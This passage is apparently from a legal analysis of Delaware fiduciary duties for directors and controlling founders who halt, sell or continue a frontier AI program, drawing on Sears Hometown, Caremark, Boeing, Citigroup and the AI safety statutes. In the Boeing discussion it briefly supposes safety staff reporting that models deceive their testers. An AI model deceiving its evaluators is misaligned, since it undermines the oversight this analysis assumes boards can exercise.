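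Lampert thought the liquidation would raise much less than the committee expected and would bring claims from third parties. When he failed to talk the directors out of it, he used his votes to change the bylaws so that a liquidation would need the approval of 90% of the board at two meetings at least thirty business days apart. He also removed two of the committee's three members.

Minority shareholders sued. Laster held that a controlling shareholder may vote against a change for his own reasons, but if he votes to change the status quo, he must not harm the company or the minority intentionally or through gross negligence. This duty is less demanding than that of directors, who must actively promote the company's interests.

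Laster then applied enhanced scrutiny, because Lampert had interfered with the board's authority and had business agreements with the company that might have swayed him. Lampert had to prove that he had acted in good faith, for a proper purpose and by reasonable means, and he succeeded. He had no written analysis, but Laster believed his testimony and noted his decades of experience in retail. Lampert had also tried to negotiate first, and he left most of the board in place.

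A founder who replaced directors to force a halt would cite Lampert's victory, but his case would be weaker because Lampert blocked a drastic plan and kept the stores open, whereas the founder would be imposing a drastic plan. The ruling would help Zuckerberg more in overturning his board's halt than in ordering a halt himself.

The founder could reply that declining to start the next training run preserves the status quo. That is plausible for a suspension, but not for closing the program. He would also need a reasonable basis for his fears. Unlike Lampert, who had lived through retail bankruptcies, he could not base them on experience, because nobody has lived through the kind of AI disaster that would justify the halt.

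Lampert was also responding to an immediate threat, since the committee had set a deadline. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* points out that the ruling left open which test applies when a controlling shareholder changes the status quo on a "clear day", when there is no such threat. A founder who acted on alarming test results would say that he faced a threat too. If he acted on a general worry about AI, a court might apply either enhanced scrutiny or the business judgment rule.

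If the founder replaced the directors to get a halt, the new board would still have to vote for it. Its members would owe the full duties of directors, and a plaintiff would ask whether they had promised the founder their votes before seeing any evidence.

### Who counts as a controlling shareholder since 2025

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144 of the state's corporate statute. According to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026), the legislature wanted to restore predictability after decisions such as *Match Group*, which had extended entire fairness review of controlling shareholders' transactions.

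Under the new definition, a person controls a company if he has most of the votes or the right to choose most of the board. Someone with at least a third of the votes also qualifies if he has managerial authority and as much power as a majority holder. Zuckerberg plainly meets the definition. Page and Brin, with 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, do not meet it individually. Together they hold a majority, but they would be a "control group" only if they had an agreement, arrangement or understanding that gave them control. It would not be enough for each to favor a halt independently.

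The one-third minimum changes who counts as a controller. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk, with about 22% of the votes, controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay plan. Page and Brin each have a larger share of the votes at Alphabet.

Some law professors argue that the courts' older, looser concept of control still applies alongside the statutory definition. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this claim "jaw-dropping". The professors can point out that the statute's definitions apply only "for purposes of this section". But another paragraph provides, without that limit, that nobody is a controlling shareholder unless he meets the new criteria. The post's skepticism seems justified, but a plaintiff suing over a halt at Alphabet would have good reason to try the professors' argument.

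The amended section also contains safe harbors. If a transaction meets the conditions, a court may not award damages or block it for breach of fiduciary duty. A transaction in which a controlling shareholder has an interest can now qualify if either an independent committee or a vote of the disinterested shareholders approves it. Earlier case law required both, as Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. Both are still required if the controlling shareholder is taking the company private, unless the deal is fair.

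If Meta's lawyers feared that a judge would see a halt as privately benefiting Zuckerberg, the board could, as a precaution, give the decision to a committee of at least two disinterested directors. The committee would need authority to reject the halt, and Zuckerberg would have to accept that it might. The committee would also have to know about his interest and act in good faith and without gross negligence.

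The legislature also freed controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness. This exemption applies without a charter clause and covers more than conflicted transactions, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025). The duty of care that Laster recognized in the Sears case therefore has much less force. A court might undo a halt that a founder recklessly forced, but he would pay damages only if he had been disloyal, acted in bad faith or taken an improper personal benefit.

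### The challenge to the amendments

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, soon tested the amendments. In April 2024 Clearway had bought assets from its majority shareholder. According to the undisputed facts in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), a committee of independent directors approved the purchase, but the shareholders never voted on it. Clearway would have needed both approvals to avoid entire fairness review under the old law, but the committee's approval could be enough under the amended section.

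Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to do equity and had extinguished existing claims. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments, unanimously according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*. The Court of Chancery can still hear these cases but must decide them under the legislature's rules. A board planning a halt can therefore rely on the safe harbors where they apply.

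### How judges have applied them

The first ruling on directors' independence under the new law would considerably help a board that halts its AI program. William Foley, the founder and chairman of the insurer Fidelity National Financial, received stock worth $50 million, and a shareholder sued without first making a demand on the board. In *Ayers v. Foley*, Will (2026) dismissed the claim.

Under the amendments, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's standards of independence, a court presumes that he is disinterested in any transaction to which he is not a party. A plaintiff can rebut this only with "substantial and particularized facts". Will held that the presumption also applies when a plaintiff tries to sue on the company's behalf without first demanding that the board do so, and that many trivial connections do not add up to a substantial one.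 According to the National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards* (2026), three of the directors had served with Foley on other boards for pay and invested in sports teams with him, but Will found those ties insufficient.

The pension fund suing Alphabet would have to overcome the same presumption for at least two directors. If Zuckerberg had a personal interest in the halt, Meta's board would have to find that each director was independent of him as well as of Meta.

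The safe harbors do not excuse every kind of carelessness. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) considered the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, to a company controlled by the father of Whole Earth's chief executive. At this stage she had to assume the truth of the complaint, which alleged that the son had secretly sent his father's firm a valuation of $9.73 a share when the stock was trading at $3.84. The directors discovered that the son had leaked information, but later sent him confidential papers about the sale and let him attend a meeting where they discussed it. The father's company eventually paid $4.875 a share.

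Will held it reasonably conceivable that the directors had been grossly negligent and that shareholders had voted on misleading information, so neither approval secured a safe harbor at that stage. She dismissed the claims against the five outside directors even without the safe harbor, because the charter protected them from damages for carelessness and the plaintiff had not alleged bad faith. Only the chief executive and the executive chairman, who had negotiated a $1.4 million consulting agreement, remained in the case.

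A board considering a halt could make a similar mistake if it kept sending board papers to a director it knew was passing the company's safety results to a competitor. It would then have trouble arguing that it had handled the conflict carefully.

### Alphabet's stake in Anthropic

That competitor might be Anthropic, in which Alphabet invests through Google. If Google stopped training stronger models, some of its customers would probably move to Anthropic, which might raise the value of Alphabet's investment. *The New York Times*, citing court filings, reported in March 2025 that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights or board seat. The percentage may well have changed since.

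If a halt raised the value of Alphabet's own stake in another company, the gain would belong to Alphabet. Every shareholder would benefit in proportion to their stock, so the stake gives no director a conflict, though a plaintiff could make it look suspicious. The stake also gives the board a modest business reason to halt, because the company would recover part of what it gave up.

Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would probably offset only a small part of its loss from a halt. Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt costs Alphabet $100 billion in value and Anthropic gains $40 billion of it. A 14% stake would return $5.6 billion to Alphabet. The directors could mention this in the minutes, but it would not come close to justifying the halt.

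A director's personal stake in another AI company can create a conflict. Suppose a venture capitalist on Alphabet's board owns $2 million of its stock and has a $30 million interest in Anthropic through his fund. If the halt reduces Alphabet's price by a fifth and raises Anthropic's value by a tenth, he loses $400,000 and gains $3 million. The amended section treats a private benefit as a "material interest" if it would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. His gain would very likely meet that test, while a tiny holding in Anthropic through an index fund would not.

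The other directors could deal with the conflict by learning the details, asking him to leave the room and voting without him. It is less clear whether the safe harbor for directors' conflicts would apply, because it covers acts "involving or between" the company and a director, or the company and another business in which a director has an interest. A license of Google's technology to Anthropic would qualify, but if Google just stopped training, Anthropic would not be a party to that decision.

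The board might then have to rely on older case law. Under that law, one conflicted director out of ten does not normally defeat the business judgment rule unless he dominates the others or hides an interest that they would have considered important. The board would be most at risk if one of its directors was a venture capitalist who argued passionately for the halt without mentioning his fund.

### A halt while a bidder is circling

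Suppose a company receives a hostile bid and its board halts the AI program a week later. The bidder says the directors did it to make the company less attractive. If the court agrees that the halt was a defense against the bid, it will apply enhanced scrutiny, the test under which a court struck down craigslist's poison pill, and the directors will have to justify the halt.

Timing would matter a great deal. If alarming test results arrived in March, the board asked for a second opinion in April and the bid came in May, a halt in June would look like the result of a process unrelated to the bid. A court would have good reason to apply the business judgment rule. If the directors first discussed safety after they read the bidder's letter, they would struggle to get that protection.

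The directors would also have to identify a danger that the bid posed to the company. They could argue that the bidder would continue the training and cause a disaster, but this argument would be weak against a cash offer for every share, because the present shareholders would be paid before the disaster happened. The danger would then be to the public, and directors cannot justify a takeover defense on that ground alone. The argument would be stronger against an offer of the bidder's own stock, because the shareholders would keep part of the risk.

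The safe harbors would not protect a takeover defense, because the legislature preserved the courts' power to block devices that a company designs to deter a change in control or in the board's membership. If the directors postponed the annual meeting to stop shareholders from electing directors who would restart training, a judge would review the postponement under enhanced scrutiny, even if the business judgment rule still protected the halt itself.

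A hostile bid for Meta could hardly succeed while Zuckerberg has most of the votes. Laster cites a long line of Delaware decisions under which a controlling shareholder has no duty to sell, even when a sale would profit the minority. Page and Brin could also defeat a bid for Alphabet if both refused.

### Selling the AI business

A board could also leave frontier AI by selling the business. The likely test depends on what it sells and to whom.

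| Sale | Likely test |
|---|---|
| AI business to an unrelated buyer | Business judgment rule |
| AI business to a controlling founder | Entire fairness, unless an independent committee or the disinterested shareholders approve it under section 144 |
| Whole company for cash to an unrelated buyer | Enhanced scrutiny, aimed at the best value reasonably available |

Selling one division is usually an ordinary business decision. Shareholders must vote if a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, so selling only its AI laboratory would probably not require a vote. Lawyers would look more carefully if the sale included the data centers.

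The board would have to explain how the sale made anything safer, since the buyer would presumably continue the work. It could sell to a more cautious company for less money, or make the buyer promise to limit training. Under the business judgment rule, the directors would need only a rational reason to think that the arrangement served their own company, for example by sparing it blame for an accident involving technology it had developed.

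A sale to the founder would be much riskier. After Lampert stopped the liquidation, he bought out Sears Hometown's minority shareholders for a total of $3.21 a share. He sincerely believed that the deal was fair but failed to prove that it was, and Laster ordered him to pay another $1.78 a share, about $18.3 million in all. If Zuckerberg persuaded Meta to give up frontier AI and then bought the laboratory cheaply for himself, his sincerity would not be enough to protect him. Approval by a properly independent committee now could, but its members would have to negotiate with a man who can remove them from the board.

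The directors would have the least freedom if they sold the whole company for cash. Suppose one bidder offers $100 a share and promises to stop training, while another offers $110 and intends to continue. If both offers are equally certain to close, the directors would very probably have to prefer the $110 offer. Revlon's board lost in court after it favored the company's noteholders in an auction. The public would be in much the same position as those noteholders, because the departing shareholders gain nothing from the public's safety.

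## What happened when other listed companies stopped a business on safety or ethical grounds?

Listed companies have given up profitable or promising businesses, and the best-known withdrawals do not seem to have led to suits for breach of directors' duties. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, CVS stopped selling tobacco in 2014, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. All three were Delaware corporations, so their directors owed the same duties as Alphabet's and Meta's do. But none gave up anything as valuable as a frontier AI program, and GM did not cite safety as its reason.

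### CVS and tobacco

In February 2014 CVS Caremark, then America's second-largest drugstore chain, said it would stop selling tobacco products by October 1, as Felberbaum reported in *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales* (2014). The company expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue from customers who came in for tobacco, and about 17 cents a share in earnings, according to its notice to investors, *Form 8-K Project Better Health* (2014). With about 1.2 billion shares outstanding, that would be roughly $200 million a year in lost earnings. PBS, quoting *Forbes*, put the lost sales at 1.6% of total revenue.

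CVS left its 2014 profit forecast and five-year projections unchanged when it decided to stop selling tobacco, because it had found other opportunities that it expected to make up for the lost profit. It told investors that the decision would bring it closer to its patients, clients and health care providers and position it for growth. According to Chain Store Age's *Record year for CVS* (2014), chief executive Larry Merlo told analysts that tobacco was inconsistent with the company's growing role in health care. The chief medical officer expected the decision to give CVS an advantage in making deals with physicians.

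For years, some shareholders had wanted CVS to go further than it planned. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors that had pressed CVS to stop selling tobacco, said its members were "thrilled" by the decision.

A Delaware judge would easily have found a rational business purpose in CVS's decision, because the company had a commercial reason as well as a moral one and stated the commercial one in its filing. An AI company could make a similar argument, for example that hospitals and banks prefer a cautious supplier, but it would have much more revenue to replace.

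### Google and Chinese censorship

Google's reasons were less commercial. On January 12, 2010, it announced that hackers had tricked human-rights activists into exposing their email accounts (Liedtke, *Google to end China censorship after e-mail breach*, 2010). In a blog post that day, Google (2010) said it was no longer willing to censor results on Google.cn and would review whether it could operate in China at all. It cited the attacks, the surveillance they had uncovered and new limits on free speech online. Google had opened Google.cn in 2006 because it believed the benefits of wider access to information outweighed its discomfort about censorship.

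The Chinese government replied that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. In March, Google (2010) announced that it would instead offer uncensored search in simplified Chinese from its Hong Kong site.

JPMorgan estimated that Google would make about $600 million in China in 2010, roughly 2.5% of its worldwide revenue the year before. The bank also warned that leaving altogether could hurt Google's long-term growth, since China's online advertising market was growing much faster than Google's other markets. Shareholders therefore stood to lose mostly forecast gains, as they would if a company halted its AI program.

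Google's January post did not estimate the cost or promise to recover it elsewhere. The directors' lawyers could still have found a business case, because people will not trust an email service that lets governments read dissidents' messages. Google never suggested it was setting shareholders' interests aside. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said the company liked the business opportunities in China and wanted to stay on different terms, according to AFP's *Google to stop censoring China Web results* (2010).

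### General Motors and Cruise

GM's Cruise program was the most like frontier AI, since it was an expensive bet on a new technology that could hurt people. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since buying it in 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's operating permits.

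On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business, growing competition and its priorities for spending capital. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year and planned to move Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for personal cars. Mathews (2024) wrote that the decision came as a surprise because GM's executives had insisted for more than a year that they were still committed to Cruise and that its robotaxis would soon be back on the streets.

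The accident may well have contributed to the decision by making the business slower and more expensive to build. But GM gave financial reasons for the exit, so the episode is weak evidence of how shareholders treat a company that stops on safety grounds. It shows that a board can drop a technology it has praised for years and give an ordinary business reason.

A GM shareholder sued over Cruise in January 2024, more than ten months before GM closed it, so the suit did not challenge the closure. *GM Execs Hid Driverless Tech And Airbag Concerns, Suit Says* (Price, 2024) reports that the derivative suit accused GM's directors and executives of downplaying safety concerns about Cruise and misrepresenting the safety of airbags. The outcome of the suit is unclear.

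Investors also brought a securities-fraud class action over statements about Cruise's technology. In March 2025 Shalina Kumar, a federal judge in Michigan, dismissed part of it. She let investors pursue the claim that Cruise and its cofounder had misled them after the accident, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025). In February 2026 she dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers. Investors had adequately alleged some misstatements, but a former Cruise executive had made them, not GM or its officers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). That defense would be less useful to Alphabet or Meta, whose chief executives regularly talk to investors about AI.

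### How much smaller the sacrifices were

| | CVS | Google | GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | About $2 billion a year in revenue | About $600 million expected from China in 2010 | Over $10 billion already invested; over $1 billion a year in savings |
| Stated reason | Role in health care, growth | Hacking, surveillance, free speech | Cost, time, competition |
| Tie to shareholder value | Explicit | Mostly implied | Explicit, with no ethical reason |
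| Fiduciary suit over the withdrawal | None found | None found | None found |

The last row does not prove that nobody sued. A shareholder may have filed a complaint that no newspaper reported, or sent the board a demand and not pursued it. The companies' shares moved by no more than a few percent on the news, so shareholders had little immediate loss to sue over.

A board that closed a frontier AI program would give up far more than GM or CVS did. Chivers reported in *Concerns grow over AI giants' hidden debts* (2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had accumulated $1.65 trillion in debt from building data centers by July 2026. That averages $330 billion a company, more than thirty times the figure Wessling gives for GM's spending on Cruise. The comparison is rough, because debt is not the same as money invested in one project, and the data centers are also used for other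 work. But a company that stopped training would still owe its lenders, whereas CVS could fill its tobacco shelves with other products.

### AI companies that have held back

Two recent examples come from the AI industry, though both are delays. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had held back its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). He rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown and argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make AI safe. If Meta's board later delayed a model, its lawyers could quote Zuckerberg, the company's controlling shareholder, on why caution is good for business. The quotation would be less useful if the board closed the whole program.

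Anthropic is closer to the case of a board that suspends training. Its shares were already trading on November 25 (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Five days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its latest model over safety concerns (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

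A lawsuit over that delay would barely have begun by early December. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Alphabet's and Meta's directors could not rely on such a charter, so a ruling in Anthropic's favor might not help them much.

### The market on September 14, 2026

Two months earlier, investors had hinted at how they might react to a slowdown. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

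On Monday morning, Alphabet's shares rose almost 2%, Microsoft's 1.6% and Meta's about 1.4%, while shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies train on, fell more than 3% (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). Nvidia closed down 3.4% (Choe, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, 2026). Alphabet and Meta probably held their gains until the close. Both belong to the communication services sector, which finished up 2.79% while technology stocks fell 1.67% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026).

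Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slows, companies such as Microsoft and Google can stop adding data centers and keep earning money from the ones they have. Their revenue could continue to grow while their spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow surged after it cut back on building warehouses following the pandemic. Nvidia would suffer because its revenue comes from that spending.

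For a board considering a halt, this suggests that lower spending could offset part of the lost growth. But investors were reacting to a possible industry-wide slowdown, which is very different from one company stopping while its competitors continue. Another analyst, Dan Ives, suggested that Meta and other developers could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. If that was why Meta's shares rose, investors were betting that Meta would keep developing AI.

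No one had stopped, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and no company had announced a change of plans, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*. Luria himself doubted that the slowdown was real.

Oil prices were also climbing that day, the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Choe noted that several software companies rebounded after earlier falls. Two of the more dramatic figures, Tiarsmith's 7% rise for Meta and 8% fall for Nvidia, were changes over the previous week, which included several days of trading before Amodei's call.

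Moves of 1% or 2% are also common for these stocks. Alphabet fell 4% on September 23, as Moadel reported in *Alphabet Drops 4%, Meta Edges Higher as AI Rotation Splits Big Tech* (2026).

A court applying the business judgment rule would not ask whether investors agreed with the directors, so it would not need share prices. Trans Union's directors lost in *Van Gorkom* although they had obtained far more than the market price, and Simeone did not get the records he wanted from Disney even though its shares had fallen sharply. A board could still mention the likely savings in its minutes, preferably with its own estimate. Share prices would matter more in a securities-fraud suit.

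### How likely is a lawsuit?

The withdrawals by CVS, Google and GM suggest that a listed company can give up a business for partly ethical reasons, or abandon a technology it has spent billions on, without obviously attracting many suits for breach of fiduciary duty. That is mildly reassuring for a board considering a short delay with a good commercial explanation.

These three cases support few further conclusions. Even if half of all such decisions led to a suit, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three did. They are also not a random sample. They are well known because the companies went through with them, while a board whose lawyers talked it out of a withdrawal would have left no public record. Companies also find it easier to act on principle when the cost is small. Shareholders did sue at Disney and Target, where the political dispute was fiercer and the losses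 were easier to see.

The size of the loss also affects whether a lawyer will take the case. A lawyer paid out of any recovery would have had little reason to sue CVS over the loss of 1.6% of its revenue, especially when the company expected to replace the profit. If a halt cut Alphabet's value by a fifth, lawyers would have far more to gain from suing, even if they expected the directors to win.

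Directors could cite CVS, Google and GM as examples of large companies that treated customers' trust, security and the cost of a risky technology as reasons to stop. These examples are not legal precedents, because no judge is known to have ruled on whether the withdrawals breached anyone's duties. The suits over Cruise concerned how GM and Cruise allegedly handled and described the program's dangers while it was still running. An AI company that continues its program also risks such suits.

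## Could directors be sued for failing to halt?

Shareholders could sue directors who kept an AI program running until it caused a disaster, but they would probably lose if the board had made an honest effort to monitor the danger. Their main claim would be that the directors failed in bad faith to oversee the company. To win, they would have to show that the directors consciously failed to set up or heed a system for monitoring serious risks, or knowingly let the company break the law. No court appears to have decided such an oversight claim over an AI catastrophe, so the guidance comes from cases about listeria, missing bolts and subprime mortgages.

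### From Caremark to Blue Bell

Lawyers often call this a Caremark claim. Caremark was a health care company that paid about $250 million following a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. In 1996 Chancellor Allen approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of legal problems reaches them.

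The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* and described two forms of the claim. In one, the directors never set up any system for reporting problems. In the other, they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about risks that needed their attention.

Both forms require bad faith. Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the directors must have known they were not doing their job, and that even gross negligence is not enough. The corporate lawyer Patrick Meson points out that a charter clause excusing carelessness does not protect them, because the claim falls under the duty of loyalty.

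Plaintiffs rarely got far with these claims, but in 2019 the shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries, one of the country's largest ice cream makers, did. After a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people, Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut down all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Managers decided whether to tell the directors about contamination. The trial court dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed in an opinion by Chief Justice Strine, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The shareholders did not have to show that anyone had specifically warned the directors, because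 food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream maker and the board had no system of its own for monitoring it.

The justices reinstated the suit but did not find the directors liable. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the facts were unusual and that the claim is still "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

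Directors of a frontier AI company who had never asked for a safety report would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. Alphabet's or Meta's directors might argue that their companies depend on advertising and don't rely on AI the way Blue Bell relied on ice cream, but that argument seems weak because both boards have told shareholders that AI is central to the business. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, interprets the cases to mean that courts may also treat one key operation of a diversified company as mission critical.

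Meson describes the directors' duty as one of process, requiring a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on AI. The directors would not need to understand how a language model works. Officers have a similar duty within their own areas, under a 2023 ruling about McDonald's. A head of AI safety who received alarming results and deliberately did nothing could therefore face a claim too.

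### How Boeing's shareholders won once and then lost

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the case proceed. According to Meson's summary of the ruling, Boeing's board had no committee for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash.

The parties settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and a long list of reforms. The board created a safety committee of independent directors, and Boeing promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise. The company also set up a safety organization reporting to that committee and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

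In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. Nobody inspected the job or recorded the removal. Regulators grounded 171 planes, and shareholders sued again.

This time the shareholders had years of board papers, obtained under section 220. They devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the safety reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026, quoting a line from the defendants' lawyers: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The shareholders' own documents showed that the board had discussed safety at every meeting and that its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Treating all that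 reporting as evidence of disloyalty would have penalized the directors for doing what *Caremark* requires.

A red flag must also resemble the disaster that follows it. The directors had heard about debris left inside aircraft and about retaliation against employees who inspected planes, but the shareholders could not connect either problem to the missing bolts. By the same reasoning, reports that a chatbot gives bad medical advice would not put an AI company's board on notice that a later model might break into a power grid.

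Some Boeing workers were wrongly using inspection stamps to certify manufacturing steps as complete. Managers told the directors in 2023 that the problem had remained steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". In the ruling, Zurn still treated this as a risk that management was working on and saw no sign that the board had to step in. Suppose an AI company's safety staff report every quarter that its models deceive their testers, and attach a plan to fix it each time. On Zurn's approach, directors who read the reports, question the staff and let training continue would probably not be acting in bad faith.

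The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn replied that the targets broke no law and that Boeing had delayed them several times when defects or regulators required it. A record of briefly postponing releases after bad test results may similarly help an AI company's directors if they are sued over an accident, even if they never ordered a longer halt.

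Law firms that defend boards welcomed the decision. Wachtell Lipton (2026) called it a reminder that documented good-faith effort protects against liability. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represented Boeing, emphasizes that judges will not second-guess honest decisions about risk. This is a fair reading of the opinion, but a critic could object that the decision lets a board collect alarming reports for years and change very little, as long as management always has a plan.

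### Is a catastrophe a business risk?

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on investments tied to subprime mortgages, and its shareholders accused the directors of ignoring signs that the market was collapsing. Chandler, who decided the craigslist case a year later, dismissed the oversight claims in February 2009. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* reports his holding that directors who have not acted in bad faith are not personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) quotes him as saying that, without the talk of red flags, the shareholders were complaining about business decisions that had "turned out poorly". He let only one claim proceed, which alleged that a $68 million severance package for the former chief executive was waste.

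Delaware judges therefore separate business risk from legal violations. A judge can hardly tell, years later, whether a bank held the right amount of mortgage debt, but can much more easily tell whether its directors knew it was violating a regulation. Directors have no discretion to knowingly let the bank break the law.

On this view, training a model that might prove dangerous is a business risk unless some law forbids it. That term seems wrong for a possible mass killing, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no say in the risk, whereas Citigroup's shareholders had chosen to own a bank. But an oversight claim would compensate only the company, and the victims would have to sue under other laws.

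In 2022, in a lawsuit over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, a Delaware judge observed that no court in the state had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which one might. A plaintiff would argue that failing to halt an AI program was such a case, and Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics argues that AI could plausibly create one. That may be right, but the judge was imagining directors who acted in bad faith, and an enormous accident does not prove bad faith.

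The *Boeing* opinion also leaves room for argument. Zurn quoted one earlier case in which a red flag meant a sign that the company was violating the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". She quoted another that required obvious and material legal violations. If an AI company caused a disaster without breaking any law, the shareholders would rely on the first case and the directors on the second. Under *Citigroup*, the directors have the stronger argument.

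### What the AI safety statutes require

Lawmakers have begun to turn part of this business risk into a legal duty, mainly through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Timing | Main duties | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
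| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale in the EU |

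None of these laws flatly prohibits training a dangerous model. New York came closest to banning the release of one. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Directors who had released such a model would cite this history in court.

The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would make it unlawful to keep selling the model in the EU, but would not by itself stop the company from training another one in California.

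SB 53 is more likely to make a decision to continue unlawful, because it requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. A company can therefore legally bind itself to stop by promising to do so in that framework.

All three companies published frameworks in 2025 that mentioned stopping. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if Meta could not reduce the risk. The threshold covers models that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. Google wrote only that its response to a dangerous capability might include putting deployment or further development on hold until it had adequate safeguards.

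Suppose a company has made Microsoft's promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53. Its reviewers conclude that the next model carries a risk the company cannot sufficiently mitigate. The directors accept this conclusion but tell the engineers to continue. A shareholder could argue that the directors knowingly caused the company to violate a statute, which is a far stronger claim than Boeing's shareholders had.

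The directors would have lawful ways to avoid that position. They could honestly disagree with the reviewers, and a judge would be reluctant to decide who was right about the safeguards. They could also amend the framework, because SB 53 allows a developer to make a material change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that deleted its promise a week after a failed test might comply with the statute, though shareholders would stress the timing. The statute also gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer Google's "might" to Microsoft's "would", so it may discourage the firm commitments that would make a halt easiest to defend.

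### Profitable lawbreaking

Once continuing an AI program is unlawful, directors may not weigh the penalty against the profit. The leading example is the case against Massey Energy, a coal company, over the April 2010 explosion that killed 29 men at its Upper Big Branch mine. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had knowingly broken mine safety laws to cut costs, and that the board had let him dominate it. Strine, then a trial judge, wrote in 2011 that nobody can be loyal to a Delaware corporation while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

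Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn a company $5 billion but clearly violate the company's published framework. At $1 million per violation, the company would still be $4.9 billion ahead after paying for a hundred violations. Directors who approved the release for that reason would still breach their duty of loyalty, and the business judgment rule would not protect them.

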